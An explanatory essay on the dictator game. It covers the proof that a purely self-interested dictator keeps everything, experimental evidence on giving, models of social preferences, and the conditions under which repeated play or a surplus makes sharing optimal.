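# Why keeping everything is optimal in a one-shot dictator game, and what would make generosity optimal instead

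## The dictator game and the proof that keeping everything is optimal

The dictator game is a two-player game in experimental economics. One player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how to divide it. The other player, the recipient, gets whatever the dictator leaves and can neither refuse the division nor respond to it. Economists therefore use the game to study what people do when generosity costs them money and has no obvious return.

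A dictator who wants only money, and whose choice has no later consequences, does best by leaving the recipient nothing. People sometimes shorten this to "every rational player keeps everything", where "rational player" stands for an own-payoff maximiser, meaning a player who wants as much as possible for themselves and gives no weight to anyone else's payoff. Players who also value other things can rationally give money away.

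### Where the game came from

The dictator game is a simplified version of the older ultimatum game, which Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze tested in the laboratory in 1982. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other accepts or refuses it. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Most proposers offered more than a token amount and many offered half. These offers were hard to interpret because the proposers may have cared about fairness or may only have feared a refusal.

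In *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) ran a game in which the recipient could not refuse the offer. They were challenging the textbook model of the firm, in which fairness has no role, and wanted to know how common fair behaviour is when nobody can enforce it. Each of 161 students in an undergraduate psychology class at Cornell University had to divide $20 with an anonymous classmate, either keeping $18 and giving $2 or keeping $10 and giving $10. The experimenters announced that they would draw eight pairs at random and pay them according to their answers, and they took precautions to keep the payments private. Of the 161 students, 122 (76 per cent) chose the even split.

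That figure is a poor guide to how people usually play. *Preferences over Income Distributions* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2007), a survey of such games, notes that other experiments found far fewer even splits, probably because the only alternative at Cornell was so lopsided. The payment rule also lowered the expected cost of generosity. Eight pairs were drawn from 161 students, so each student had at most about one chance in ten of receiving any money, and the $8 given up by choosing an even split was worth no more than about 80 cents on average.

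A second stage tested whether students would pay to reward someone who had been fair to another person. The experimenters matched each student with two others from the class. If one of the two had split evenly and the other had taken $18, the student could either take $5 and give $5 to the even splitter, or take $6 and give $6 to the one who had taken $18. The person not chosen got nothing. Rewarding the even splitter cost the student $1, and 74 per cent of students did so. The share was 88 per cent (107 of 122) among students who had split evenly themselves and 31 per cent (12 of 39) among those who had taken $18.

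Kahneman and colleagues then ran this second stage alone with another Cornell class and paid every participant. Twenty-six of the 32 students (81 per cent) gave up the dollar. The second stage is a dictator game with two possible recipients, but the dictator knows how each of them behaved earlier. Engelmann and Strobel interpret the result as indirect reciprocity, meaning that the students treated people according to how those people had treated others.

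In the classic version of the game, the dictator divides a fixed sum freely instead of picking from two options. This version comes from *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues, 1994). EconPort's online handbook entry, *Dictator Game*, dates the game itself from that paper. According to the entry, the game was designed to control for strategic behaviour. Because only one player acts, an experimenter need not wonder what that player expected the other to do.

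### The proof

Suppose a dictator has $10 to divide in whole dollars. A strategy is a full plan of what a player will do, and this dictator has eleven, from keeping nothing to keeping all $10. A payoff is what a player ends up with, measured here in dollars. One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the other players do.

Keeping $10 pays the dictator $10, keeping $9 pays $9, and so on. More generally, let M be the sum and x the amount the dictator keeps, anywhere between 0 and M. The recipient takes no action, so the dictator's payoff is x. For any x below M, keeping everything pays M − x more. Keeping everything therefore strictly dominates every other division and is the only optimal choice.

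The proof requires no belief about the recipient, who may be rich or poor, grateful or resentful. As long as the dictator prefers more money to less, it also doesn't matter how they feel about risk or that an extra dollar means less to someone who already has plenty. Randomising does not help, because a coin toss between keeping $10 and keeping $5 yields $7.50 on average, which is worse than $10 for certain. A small chance of payment, as in the Cornell class, only makes the gain from keeping everything smaller. If the experimenter carries out the choice with probability p, keeping everything yields p(M − x) more on average than keeping a smaller amount x, and that is positive for any p above zero.

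An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. The dictator game has exactly one, in which the dictator keeps everything. Grech, Nax and Soos (2022) remark in *Incentivization matters* that the basic version is "not even a game, strictly speaking". It is a decision problem, because only the dictator has a choice to make and the recipient must accept the result.

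Strict dominance also settles the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) gives the standard argument that defecting strictly dominates cooperating, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Yet both players would be better off if both cooperated. In the dictator game, there is no division that both players would prefer to the selfish one, because every division adds up to $10 and each dollar the recipient gains is a dollar the dictator loses. The surplus from sharing, which is how much more a transfer is worth to the recipient than it costs the dictator, is therefore zero when both count in dollars.

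### Why the ultimatum game needs a longer argument

Once the recipient can refuse, the dominance argument fails. In an ultimatum game over the same $10, the proposer gets nothing if the recipient refuses the offer. If the recipient refuses anything under $4, the proposer gets $6 by offering $4 and nothing by offering $1, but if the recipient accepts everything, offering $1 is better because the proposer gets $9. The best offer depends on what the recipient will do, so the proposer needs a belief about how the recipient will respond. *Direct Tests*, a paper on models of social preferences, points out that beliefs about the other player's future actions, and guesses at the intentions behind past ones, can affect behaviour in the ultimatum game but are irrelevant in the dictator game.

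Game theorists supply the missing belief by backward induction, which means solving the last move first and then working back. The recipient moves last. A recipient who maximises their own payoff will accept $1, because the alternative is nothing, and will accept any larger offer for the same reason. An offer of zero leaves them indifferent. A proposer who knows this offers $1 and keeps $9, or offers nothing and keeps $10 if they are confident that an indifferent recipient will agree. As Kahneman and colleagues state the solution, the proposer should offer a token payment and the recipient should accept any positive offer.

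The low offer resembles the dictator's choice, but it also requires that the recipient be an own-payoff maximiser and that the proposer know this. There is another equilibrium, in which the recipient plans to refuse anything below $5 and the proposer offers $5. Neither gains by changing only their own plan, because a lower offer would earn the proposer nothing and the recipient cannot do better than accept the $5. Backward induction rules this equilibrium out because a recipient who was actually offered $1 would do better to take it, so an own-payoff maximiser would not carry out the threat to refuse.

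Real recipients do reject low offers in an ultimatum game. In another experiment in the 1986 paper, students at the University of British Columbia marked which divisions of $10 they would accept from a student they did not know. Across three samples, the average minimum ranged from $2.00 to $2.59, and between 51 and 59 per cent of the students demanded more than $1.50. A proposer who offered these students $1.50 would have kept $8.50 less than half the time, averaging roughly $3.50 to $4.20. An even split that everybody accepts pays $5. Offering half can therefore be the selfish choice, so generous offers in an ultimatum game are weak evidence of generosity. When Forsythe and colleagues ran both the ultimatum and dictator games with real payments, the outcomes differed significantly, and they concluded that fairness alone could not explain the behaviour.

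### Playing again with the same dictator

A dictator who will meet the same recipient again still has no reason to be generous if the same player is always the dictator and the sum is always the same.

Economists use a discount factor, γ (gamma), to compare payoffs that arrive at different times. It is the weight on the next round's payoff relative to this round's, and it is at least 0 and less than 1. It can also represent the chance that another round follows, in which case the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the players expect ten rounds, so a dictator who gets a new $10 each round expects to collect $100 in total by always keeping everything, or $50 by always splitting evenly.

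More complicated plans, such as being generous early and selfish later, do no better. If the dictator keeps x₁ in the first round, x₂ in the second and so on, the total is x₁ + γx₂ + γ²x₃ + …. Generosity in one round does not enlarge the sum in the next, so each amount can be as large as M whatever the others are, and the total is largest when the dictator keeps M in every round. With γ = 0.9, giving away $5 in the third round costs 0.9 × 0.9 × $5, or $4.05, and gains the dictator nothing in any other round, because the recipient never gets a turn to respond. A more patient dictator, with γ closer to 1, gives later rounds more weight, but keeping everything pays more in those rounds too.

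Mazzolini and Celani (2019), in *Generosity, Selfishness and Exploitation as Optimal Greedy Strategies for Resource Sharing*, also prove that keeping everything is optimal, as a special case of a larger model in which a player's health can depend on how much food they receive. In the special case, health does not depend on food, so one player always divides and the amount is always a. The dictator can split it evenly or take a larger fraction, (1 + δ)/2, where δ is the inequity strength. At δ = 1 the dictator takes everything. The selfish choice gives the dictator aδ/2 more in the current round and does not change the value of later rounds, so its advantage is aδ/2 in every round and for every discount factor. With $10 and δ = 1, the advantage is $5. Mazzolini and Celani give this result as their reason for adding a mechanism to the game, since a greedy player will share only if the current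 division affects how much there is to divide in later rounds.

### What the proof assumes

The arguments for the single game and for the permanent dictator rest on five assumptions.

1. Only the dictator's own money counts.
2. The choice does not affect the sums available later.
3. The recipient cannot respond, whether by refusing, punishing or repaying.
4. The roles are fixed, and both players know them.
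5. The dictator's choice cannot depend on how the recipient would choose in the dictator's place.

The assumption that players care only about their own money is an addition to standard game theory. As *Translucent Players* (2014) describes the standard theory, a player has a utility function and beliefs about what the others are doing, and is rational if their strategy is a best response to those beliefs. The theory does not restrict what goes into the utility function, so a dictator who prefers $5 each to $10 for one and nothing for the other is rational to split. The Cornell students who split evenly therefore broke no rule of rationality, but their choices are evidence against the view that people maximise only their own payoffs. According to *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences*, experimenters first showed with the dictator game that some people do not act to maximise their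 money.

The assumptions about later sums and about responses are easy to confuse because both stop the division from having any further effect on the dictator. A hungry recipient who is too weak to find food the next day has not responded strategically, but the dictator may still lose if the recipient would have brought food back and divided it. A recipient who refuses an offer does respond, and the dictator loses immediately, without a second round.

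The proof doesn't require roles to be fixed and known in advance. Grech and colleagues describe a laboratory procedure in which every participant writes down a division and the experimenter then draws lots to decide who will be a dictator and whose answers go unused. A participant's answer matters only if they become a dictator, and in that case they face the ordinary problem. If a participant becomes the dictator with probability p and otherwise receives r on average from somebody else, their expected payoff is px + (1 − p)r. Since the participant's choice doesn't affect r, x = M is still best. Uncertainty about roles changes the answer only when combined with something else, such as a rule that one choice binds both players whichever of them becomes the dictator.

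Standard theory assumes that a player's choice cannot depend on the other player's way of choosing. A player who considers switching strategies holds their beliefs about everyone else fixed, as *Translucent Players* makes explicit. Douglas Hofstadter questioned this in 1983 with an idea he called superrationality. *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017) reconstructs his argument for symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and matching payoffs. If reasoning is as objective as arithmetic, all rational players will reach the same answer, so each should choose the answer that is best when everyone chooses it. This argument doesn't apply to a dictator game with fixed roles, which is not symmetric and in which the recipient makes no decision. It could apply only if the players took turns or chose before learning their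 roles.

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, built a version in which each player's strategy is a short text in ordinary language that everyone can read. Every strategy meets every other once as dictator and once as recipient, and the dictator either splits the sum equally or takes all of it. A large language model reads both texts and applies the dictator's, which may base the decision on how the recipient's strategy would treat others. Glass found that always taking is no longer dominant in this setting and that other strategies weakly dominate it, which means they do at least as well against every opponent and better against some. A player who always takes collects the whole sum as dictator, but many other strategies respond to that player's text by taking everything when they are dictator. The proof fails at the step where the dictator's payoff is x and depends on nothing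 else, because how a player divides the sum as dictator now affects what that player receives as recipient.

Some of the reward for sharing in that tournament comes from Glass's payoff function, the logarithm of one plus the amount received, which makes the second half of a sum worth much less than the first. With a sum of 60, receiving half adds about five times as much to a player's payoff as giving half away subtracts. If the payoff were in dollars, the gain and the loss would be equal. With $10 to divide on each turn, each player would get $10 over two turns, either as $5 and $5 if both share or as $10 and nothing if both take. The proof that taking is best no longer holds once strategies are visible, but with dollar payoffs mutual sharing still earns no more than mutual taking.

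## Rational players who value more than their own money

A dictator who cares about more than their own money may do best to give some of it away, even in a one-shot game. Economists use the term social preferences for preferences that depend on other people's payoffs as well as one's own, and have built several models of how much a dictator with such preferences should give.

Gintis (2005) recounts a productive period of research in which experimenters generally attributed unselfish behaviour to irrationality and faulty reasoning. Fehr and Schmidt (2006) note that Adam Smith, Gary Becker, Kenneth Arrow, Paul Samuelson and Amartya Sen all recognised that people care about others, even though economists routinely assumed self-interest. But standard theory leaves open what people want, so economists test rationality by checking whether someone chooses consistently.

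### Testing givers for consistency

A single choice cannot show whether a dictator is inconsistent, so Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked 176 economics students to make eight or eleven choices each. The students divided tokens, and the experimenters varied the price of giving by changing how much a token was worth to each player. In one problem, each of 60 tokens was worth one point to a student who kept it and two points to the recipient. In another, a token was worth two points if kept and one if passed on. Each point was worth 10 cents. The experimenters picked one problem at random and carried it out with another student as the recipient.

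Suppose a student divides 60 tokens in each of two problems. In the first, a token is worth one point if kept and two if passed. The student keeps 50 and passes 10, so the student gets 50 points and the recipient gets 20. In the second, a token is worth two points if kept and one if passed. The student keeps 10 and passes 50, so the student gets 20 points and the recipient gets 50. In each problem, the student could have produced the outcome they chose in the other and had 15 tokens left over. No stable ranking of outcomes in which more points are better could produce both choices.

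The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out contradictions of this kind, including longer loops through several choices. A person could have been maximising a well-behaved utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) if and only if their choices satisfy GARP.

Eighteen of the 176 students violated at least one of the three consistency axioms that Andreoni and Miller checked, but for most of them a tiny change in one choice would have removed the violation. Only three had serious violations, so more than 98 per cent were consistent or very nearly so. The test was fairly demanding, since simulated players who chose at random violated the axioms 78 per cent of the time with eight problems and 95 per cent with eleven. Simulated players whose choices came from different real students violated them 76 and 86 per cent of the time, so the consistency came from each student's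 own pattern of choices and not simply from everyone giving similar amounts.

The students chose consistently but had very different goals. Seventy-six followed one of three simple rules exactly, and Andreoni and Miller assigned each of the other 100 to the closest rule.

| Rule | Exact fits | Share, including near fits | Points for self and other when giving is cheap | Points for self and other when giving is expensive |
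|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own payoff | 40 | 47% | 60 and 0 | 120 and 0 |
| Equalise payoffs | 25 | 30% | 40 and 40 | 40 and 40 |
| Maximise the total | 11 | 22% | 0 and 120 | 120 and 0 |

The last two columns show what each rule requires in the two 60-token problems. A student who maximises the total looks completely selfless in one and like an own-payoff maximiser in the other, so a single dictator game can easily misclassify people. The average student also responded to price, passing on 12.8 of 40 tokens when each was worth three times as much to the recipient, and 8.0 when each was worth three times as much to the student. In *Giving according to GARP*, a retrospective on the experiment, Eckel (2021) compares this response to how consumers react to prices.

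The estimated share of selfish students may be too high because, as Engelmann and Strobel point out, each student could also receive money from someone else's decision. A student who wanted equal payoffs but expected other people to be selfish might have kept more to make up for it.

### A dislike of unequal payoffs

The best-known model of social preferences comes from Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, published in 1999. They kept the assumption of rationality and changed only what players want. In their model, people like money but dislike inequality between themselves and others, and they dislike it at least as much when they are behind as when they are ahead. If a player receives x and the other player receives y, the first player's utility is

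U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0).

The weight α (alpha) applies to being behind and β (beta) to being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than α. They consider β = 1 very implausible because a player would then be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce their own lead.

Take a dictator with $10 who keeps x and leaves 10 − x. As long as x is at least $5, the dictator is ahead by 2x − 10, so

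U = x − β(2x − 10) = (1 − 2β)x + 10β.

With β = 0.3, the dictator's utility is 0.4x + 3. Keeping everything gives 7 and splitting evenly gives 5, so the dictator keeps everything. With β = 0.6, utility is 6 − 0.2x. Keeping everything gives 4 and splitting evenly gives 5, so the dictator splits evenly. The threshold is β = 1/2, because giving away a dollar costs the dictator $1 and narrows the gap by $2. Nobody in the model gives more than half, because each dollar past that point leaves the dictator with less money and widens the gap in the recipient's favor.

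In this model, utility is a straight line in x between $5 and $10, so a dictator does best by giving either nothing or exactly half. A gift of $2 or $3 can be optimal only if β is exactly 1/2, in which case every division in that range is equally good. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that the data clearly refute this prediction, since about 60 per cent of dictators in the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues gave something between nothing and half. To fix this, they let the discomfort of being ahead grow faster as the gap widens.

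A curved function of this sort is already part of the model in Ockenfels and Bolton (2000), in *ERC*, whose title stands for equity, reciprocity and competition. Their players care about their own money and about their share of the total, and with two players the ideal share is one half. One simple function of this type is

v = x − 25(x/10 − 1/2)².

Keeping all $10 gives 3.75, an even split gives 5, and keeping $7 gives 6, which is the maximum. This dictator gives $3.

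The straight-line model can explain gifts of exactly half but not smaller ones, and the curved model has the opposite problem. Close to an even split, a small departure from fairness hardly matters under the curved model, while the extra money counts in full. A dictator who keeps $5.01 instead of $5.00 gains a cent and suffers a penalty worth a small fraction of a cent. However large the penalty factor is, keeping slightly more than half is better than keeping exactly half, at least if the dictator can divide the money finely enough. Engelmann and Strobel note that this can be avoided only by dropping the assumption that a player with a given share always prefers more money.

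### When a gift makes the outcome less equal

In an ordinary dictator game, a gift of up to half makes the outcome more equal and the recipient better off, so it doesn't show which of these the dictator wanted. Cox and Sadiraj (2010) separated the two motives in *Direct Tests of Individual Preferences for Efficiency and Equity*. Both players started with $15, made up of a $5 fee for attending and another $10. The dictator could send any whole number of dollars up to $10, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent.

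The dictator and the recipient start with equal amounts, so giving nothing keeps them equal. A gift of s leaves the dictator with 15 − s and the recipient with 15 + 3s, a gap of 4s. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, the dictator's utility is 15 − s − 4αs, which falls with every dollar sent. The model of Ockenfels and Bolton also predicts a gift of zero, because the dictator starts with the ideal share.

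Nineteen of the 30 dictators gave something anyway. The average gift was $3.60, which left the dictator with $11.40 and the recipient with $25.80. Ordinary selfishness explains why the other eleven gave nothing, so inequality aversion is not needed to explain anyone's choice. The dictators who gave could not have been trying to impress anybody, since neither the experimenters nor the other participants could find out who had sent what. Many of the givers said it cost them only $1 to give the other person $3.

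The result is strong evidence that dislike of inequality is not the general motive for giving, but it is weaker evidence about how people feel when they have more than the other player, because no dictator in this game was ever in that position.

A simple wish to increase the total does not explain the choices well either. Someone who valued every extra dollar in the total equally would send all $10 or nothing. In the earlier version of the paper, *Direct Tests of Models of Social Preferences* (Cox and Sadiraj, 2005), only 13 per cent of dictators sent everything and about half sent some amount in between. In another treatment, 33 dictators got $15 whatever they chose and decided what three other people would receive. Only five picked $5, $7 and $38, which had the highest total. Twenty-three picked $5, $20 and $20, and five picked $5, $11 and $11, as both models of inequality aversion predict.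 Cox and Sadiraj favour a model they call egocentric altruism, in which people always value a gain to someone else, but less than the same gain to themselves when both have the same amount. They value the other person's gain more the poorer that person is. This model is consistent with every choice in the tripling game and with 85 per cent of the choices in this one.

Some people do resent being behind. In one session, Andreoni and Miller fixed how many tokens each player would get and asked 34 students to choose a token's value, from 0 to 10 cents. When the student had 10 tokens and the other player had 130, seven of the 34 chose less than 10 cents, giving up money to shrink the other player's lead. Even these students do not fit the models well. If a token is worth v cents, Fehr-Schmidt utility is v(10 − 120α), so anyone with α above 1/12 should make the tokens worthless, and only one student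 ever did. In the model of Ockenfels and Bolton, the student's share is 1/14 at any positive value, so the student has no reason to choose less than 10 cents.

### Giving for its own sake and giving to look fair

In all these models, the dictator ranks outcomes by how much each player ends up with. James Andreoni's theory of warm glow, published in 1989 and 1990, adds satisfaction from the act of giving. A dictator who feels it gives until the glow from one more dollar is worth less than the dollar. If a third party also pays the recipient, an altruist who only wants the recipient to have a certain amount will give less, but a dictator who gives purely for the glow will give as much as before.

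A classroom experiment in Granada suggests that people care about their own part in causing an outcome. Brañas-Garza, Duran and Espinosa (2005), in *The role of personal involvement and responsibility in dictatorial allocations*, asked students to award an indivisible prize of 10 units, which counted towards their course grade, either to themselves or to a classmate. Those who took the prize then had an unexpected chance to give up some units so that the classmate would get 10 as well. They offered 2.69 units on average, and 82 per cent offered something. Other students chose which of two classmates got the prize, and received 10 units themselves either way. Given the same chance to help the classmate who had missed out, they offered 1.72 units on average, and 64 per cent offered something. The classmate had nothing in both cases, but students offered more when they had profited from that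 classmate's loss. This looks more like relief from guilt than a warm glow, though neither feeling depends only on the final payoffs.

Dictators may also want other people to think well of them. Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50-50 Norm*, used this motive to explain why so many gifts are exactly half, why hardly anyone gives more, and why gifts just below half are often rare. In their model, dictators differ in how much they care about fairness, and only the dictator knows how much. An audience sees the gift and infers from it how much the dictator cares. The pleasure of being fair follows a smooth curve that peaks at an even split, so without the audience nobody would give exactly half, for the same reason as in Ockenfels and Bolton's model.

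When others are watching, dictators can appear fairer than they are by giving a little more. Fairer dictators then have to give even more to distinguish themselves, and they are willing to because they value reducing the inequality more. This pushes gifts up towards half, but no further. A gift of 60 per cent is also unequal, and the fairest dictators mind that most, so giving more than half doesn't show that someone is fair. The fairest dictators therefore can't distinguish themselves by giving more, and all give exactly half.

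The gap just below half follows from this clustering. Someone with $20 who gives $9 instead of $10 gains $1 but no longer looks like one of the fair-minded people who give half. If that loss of reputation is as bad as losing $2, giving $9 is a mistake. A dictator who will look less fair anyway does better to keep much more. The model also has other equilibria, which Andreoni and Bernheim rule out with an assumption about what the audience would infer from an unexpected gift. They acknowledge that experiments have raised doubts about such assumptions in general.

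To test the model, they gave the audience another possible explanation for a small gift. Pairs of students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had $20 to divide, and everyone in the room would learn who the dictators were and how much each recipient got. With a known probability, chance would decide the division instead of the dictator. In one version, a division decided by chance gave the recipient $1 or $19 with equal probability, so the audience could not tell whether the dictator had chosen a $1 gift. Dictators made a decision only after learning that it would count.

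When the probability of a random outcome was zero, 69 per cent of the dictators in this version gave half and 3 per cent gave $1. When it was three quarters, 34 per cent gave half and 48 per cent gave $1. In a parallel version, the random outcome left the recipient with either nothing or everything. More dictators gave nothing there as the probability rose, and nobody gave $1. Most of the shift came as the probability rose from zero to one half, and the further rise to three quarters made no significant difference.

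The probability of intervention did not change the possible payoffs for a dictator whose decision counted, so preferences over final payoffs cannot explain why so many people switched to $1. Image may not be the only motive, since a third of the dictators still gave half when they had an excellent excuse not to.

Andreoni and Bernheim treat a good image as something people want for its own sake, but they add that wanting it could reflect a concern about how others will treat the dictator later. In that case, even a dictator with no social preferences might give to maximise their own payoff, because the assumption that the choice has no later consequences would be false.

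### Whether a fitted preference explains anything

Explaining generosity by preferences is circular when the only evidence is one choice, or when a theorist adds a new preference after each surprising result. Any single gift is optimal under some utility function. If a dictator gives $3, an economist can always say that the dictator had a preference for giving $3, but that only redescribes the gift. Similarly, if "self-interest" covers whatever a person happens to want, calling people self-interested is uninformative.

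It is much less convincing when the same preference has to explain choices at several prices. Andreoni and Miller's students could have failed the consistency test, as most of the random players did. Andreoni and Miller also used the fitted preferences to predict behaviour in other games. For a prisoner's dilemma they had run earlier, the fitted preferences implied that between 6 and 22 per cent of choices would be cooperative, and the actual average was 20 per cent. The predictions were less accurate for public goods games, in which each player can keep money or put it into a fund that benefits the whole group. They were roughly right for the first round, but people contributed less than predicted in the last. Andreoni and Miller regard these comparisons as only suggestive, because the games differ in several ways from their dictator game.

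Models of inequality aversion have made testable predictions, some of which failed and some of which succeeded. Fehr and Schmidt applied a single assumed distribution of α and β to several games. It implied that groups of four would almost never sustain cooperation in a typical public goods game, but that 61 per cent of groups could do so if members were able to punish each other. In the experiments they drew on, 73 per cent of players contributed nothing when there was no punishment, and about 80 per cent cooperated fully when there was. Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked later questioned whether such exercises test the model or merely fit it to the data, and Fehr and Schmidt replied in *On Inequity Aversion* (2010).

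A stricter test, which Fehr and Schmidt proposed in 1999, is to measure a person's weights in one game and use them to predict what the same person does in another. Engelmann and Strobel describe such an experiment by Mariana Blanco, Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann. Dictators chose between £20 for themselves with nothing for the recipient, and £x for each, with x running from 0 to 20. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, the first option is worth 20 − 20β and the second is worth x, so a person's β can be calculated from the x at which they switch. Someone who is indifferent at £12 each has a β of 0.4.

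Sixty-one of the 72 dictators were consistent within this game, never turning down an equal split after accepting a smaller one. But the experiment gave little support to the model when the same people also played an ultimatum game, a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. For 38 per cent of them, β was larger than α, which the model does not allow. Most people seem to have stable preferences about giving when only the price changes, but the weight they put on being ahead in a dictator game poorly predicts what they will do in a different game.

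## Why playing again is not enough when a share is worth the same to both sides

A permanent dictator has no reason to share, because the recipient never gets a turn. Suppose instead that two own-payoff maximisers meet every round and toss a fair coin to decide who divides a new $100. If both value money in proportion to its amount, neither can get the other to share by sharing and threatening to stop if the other keeps everything, even though each will often be the recipient.

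If both players always split evenly, each gets $50 a round. If both always keep everything, each gets $100 in half the rounds and nothing in the rest, which also averages $50 a round. A dictator who keeps $100 today instead of $50 gains $50. The partner can retaliate by never sharing again, but the first player still averages $50 a round from then on, so the retaliation costs them nothing, however long the game lasts.

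More elaborate threats fail too. A player who always keeps everything as dictator gets at least $50 a round on average, whatever the partner does. In equilibrium, each player therefore expects at least $50 a round, and because the two incomes add up to $100, each expects exactly $50. A dictator who deviates by taking everything can still secure $50 a round afterwards, so they gain the extra money and lose nothing later. The dictator therefore keeps the whole sum in every equilibrium and at every discount factor.

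Neither a biased coin nor strict turns would change this. A player who divides the money in 70 per cent of rounds can average $70 a round by keeping everything, so always splitting evenly would cost that player $20 a round. If the players take strict turns, the current dictator would like the partner to share next time, but losing all future sharing costs at most $25 in present value, less than the $50 gained by keeping everything now.

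The result Mazzolini and Celani proved for a permanent dictator also holds in their model when the players swap roles at random, if food does not affect health. Their proof does not cover threats, because their players respond only to the current state of the game and not to past divisions. The argument from the fixed total also covers players who remember everything.

### Nowak's five rules applied to an even split

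Biologists describe the same obstacle in terms of costs and benefits. Nowak's *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006) gives conditions under which five mechanisms allow natural selection to favour cooperation. A cooperator incurs a cost c to give another individual a benefit b, both measured in fitness (roughly, reproductive success). A defector does neither.

| Mechanism | Condition | Meaning of the symbols | Condition when b = c |
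|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | b/c > 1/r | r is the relatedness of the two individuals | r above 1 |
| Direct reciprocity | b/c > 1/w | w is the chance that the same two play another round | w above 1 |
| Indirect reciprocity | b/c > 1/q | q is the chance of knowing someone's reputation | q above 1 |
| Network reciprocity | b/c > k | k is the number of neighbours each individual has | k below 1 |
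| Group selection | b/c > 1 + n/m | n is the maximum group size and m the number of groups | n/m below 0 |

All five conditions require b to be greater than c, because relatedness and probabilities cannot exceed 1, each individual in a network has at least one neighbour, and group sizes are positive. In an even split, b and c are equal, as Mazzolini and Celani point out, because the recipient gains exactly what the dictator gives up.

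Helping a relative can spread the helper's genes because the relative may carry copies of them. Under Hamilton's rule, kin selection favors helping a full sibling, whose relatedness is 1/2, only if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. Even identical twins, with a relatedness of 1, gain nothing by passing food between them if it is worth the same to both.

Nowak derives the condition for direct reciprocity by comparing constant defection with tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Two tit-for-tat players each gain b − c per round, or (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. A constant defector who meets a tit-for-tat player gains b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat can resist defectors only if (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, or w > c/b. If b equals c, two tit-for-tat players gain nothing however long they play, while a defector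 gains b.

These rules describe which strategies spread through a population, not what a calculating player should choose, and some of them make strong simplifications. The group selection rule, for example, assumes that groups rarely split and that payoffs have only a small effect on fitness. But the need for a surplus does not depend on these simplifications. If a transfer is worth no more to the recipient than to the giver, a population of sharers does no better on average than a population of keepers. Nowak usually assumes that b is greater than c, since cooperation is otherwise "nonsensical".

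### Adding a surplus

Repeating the game can support sharing when a transfer is worth more to the recipient than to the dictator. This might happen because a recipient who gets enough can keep earning, or because money matters more to someone who has none.

As an example of the second case, suppose the value of an amount of money is its square root. Then $100 is worth 10, $50 is worth about 7.07 and nothing is worth 0. In a single game the dictator still keeps everything, because 10 is more than 7.07. Over many rounds, always sharing yields 7.07 a round, while always keeping yields an average of 5, since each player gets 10 half the time and 0 the other half. Giving away $50 reduces the value of the dictator's money by 2.93 and is worth 7.07 to the recipient, so the surplus is 4.14. Since the roles are random, each player gets half of it on average, or 2.07 a round.

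This conclusion doesn't require comparing one person's happiness with another's, because each player compares only their own options: $50 every round, or a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Someone who values money at its square root is risk averse. They would accept a certain $25 in place of the coin toss, because both have an average value of 5 to them, and sharing gives them a certain $50.

A threat to stop sharing now has some force. A dictator who keeps everything gains 2.93 once. If the partner never shares again and the dictator responds in kind, the dictator loses 2.07 in each later round, and the present value of those losses is 2.07 × γ/(1 − γ). Sharing is therefore worthwhile if

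2.93 ≤ 2.07 × γ/(1 − γ),

which means that γ must be at least about 0.59. That corresponds to an expected 2.4 rounds, including the current one. At γ = 0.9 the defector loses 18.6 in later rounds and should share. At γ = 0.5 the loss is only 2.07, so keeping everything pays.

The threshold in this coin-toss game is 2c/(b + c) for any cost c and benefit b. Nowak's threshold for direct reciprocity would be c/b, or 0.41 with these numbers. It is lower because both of his players can help in every round, whereas here only the dictator can. Both thresholds rise to 1 as the benefit falls towards the cost, and γ is always less than 1, so it cannot reach either threshold when the benefit equals the cost.

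A player who punishes a defection by refusing to share also loses 2.07 a round, so both players would gain by making up. A dictator who expects this has less reason to fear the threat. A shorter punishment may be easier to believe, and it can be enough if the players are patient. At γ = 0.9, a defector gains 2.93, then loses 1.86 if sharing stops for one round or 3.54 if it stops for two, so two rounds are enough.

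### Insurance without enforceable contracts

Economists have studied the same problem in farming villages, where a household with a good harvest may help one whose crop has failed even though no court would enforce the arrangement. In 1988, Miles Kimball modelled such arrangements as repeated games and called them farmers' cooperatives. Richardson reports in *The Prudent Village* (2005) that Kimball used Deirdre McCloskey's data on medieval crop yields to show that these cooperatives should have existed in medieval English villages. McCloskey had argued that peasants scattered their land around the village to reduce the risk of crop failure because they had no institutions for sharing it, but Richardson concludes that they did have them.

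*Reciprocity Without Commitment* (Coate and Ravallion, 1993) works out the best arrangement that two self-interested households with independent incomes could sustain. A household will make a transfer only if it loses no more today than the present value of the insurance it would forfeit by refusing. Economists call an arrangement self-enforcing if it meets this condition for every household in every possible situation.

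Laczó (2008), in *Riskiness, Risk Aversion, and Risk Sharing*, gives a formula for the lowest discount factor at which full sharing is self-enforcing. Let C be the cost to the giver of the largest transfer that full sharing ever requires, and G the average gain per round from sharing instead of living on one's own income. The threshold is

γ* = C/(C + G).

A household owes the largest transfer when it has the best possible income and the other household has the worst. If it is willing to give then, it will give in every other case. In the square-root example, C is 2.93 and G is 2.07, which again gives a threshold of 0.59.

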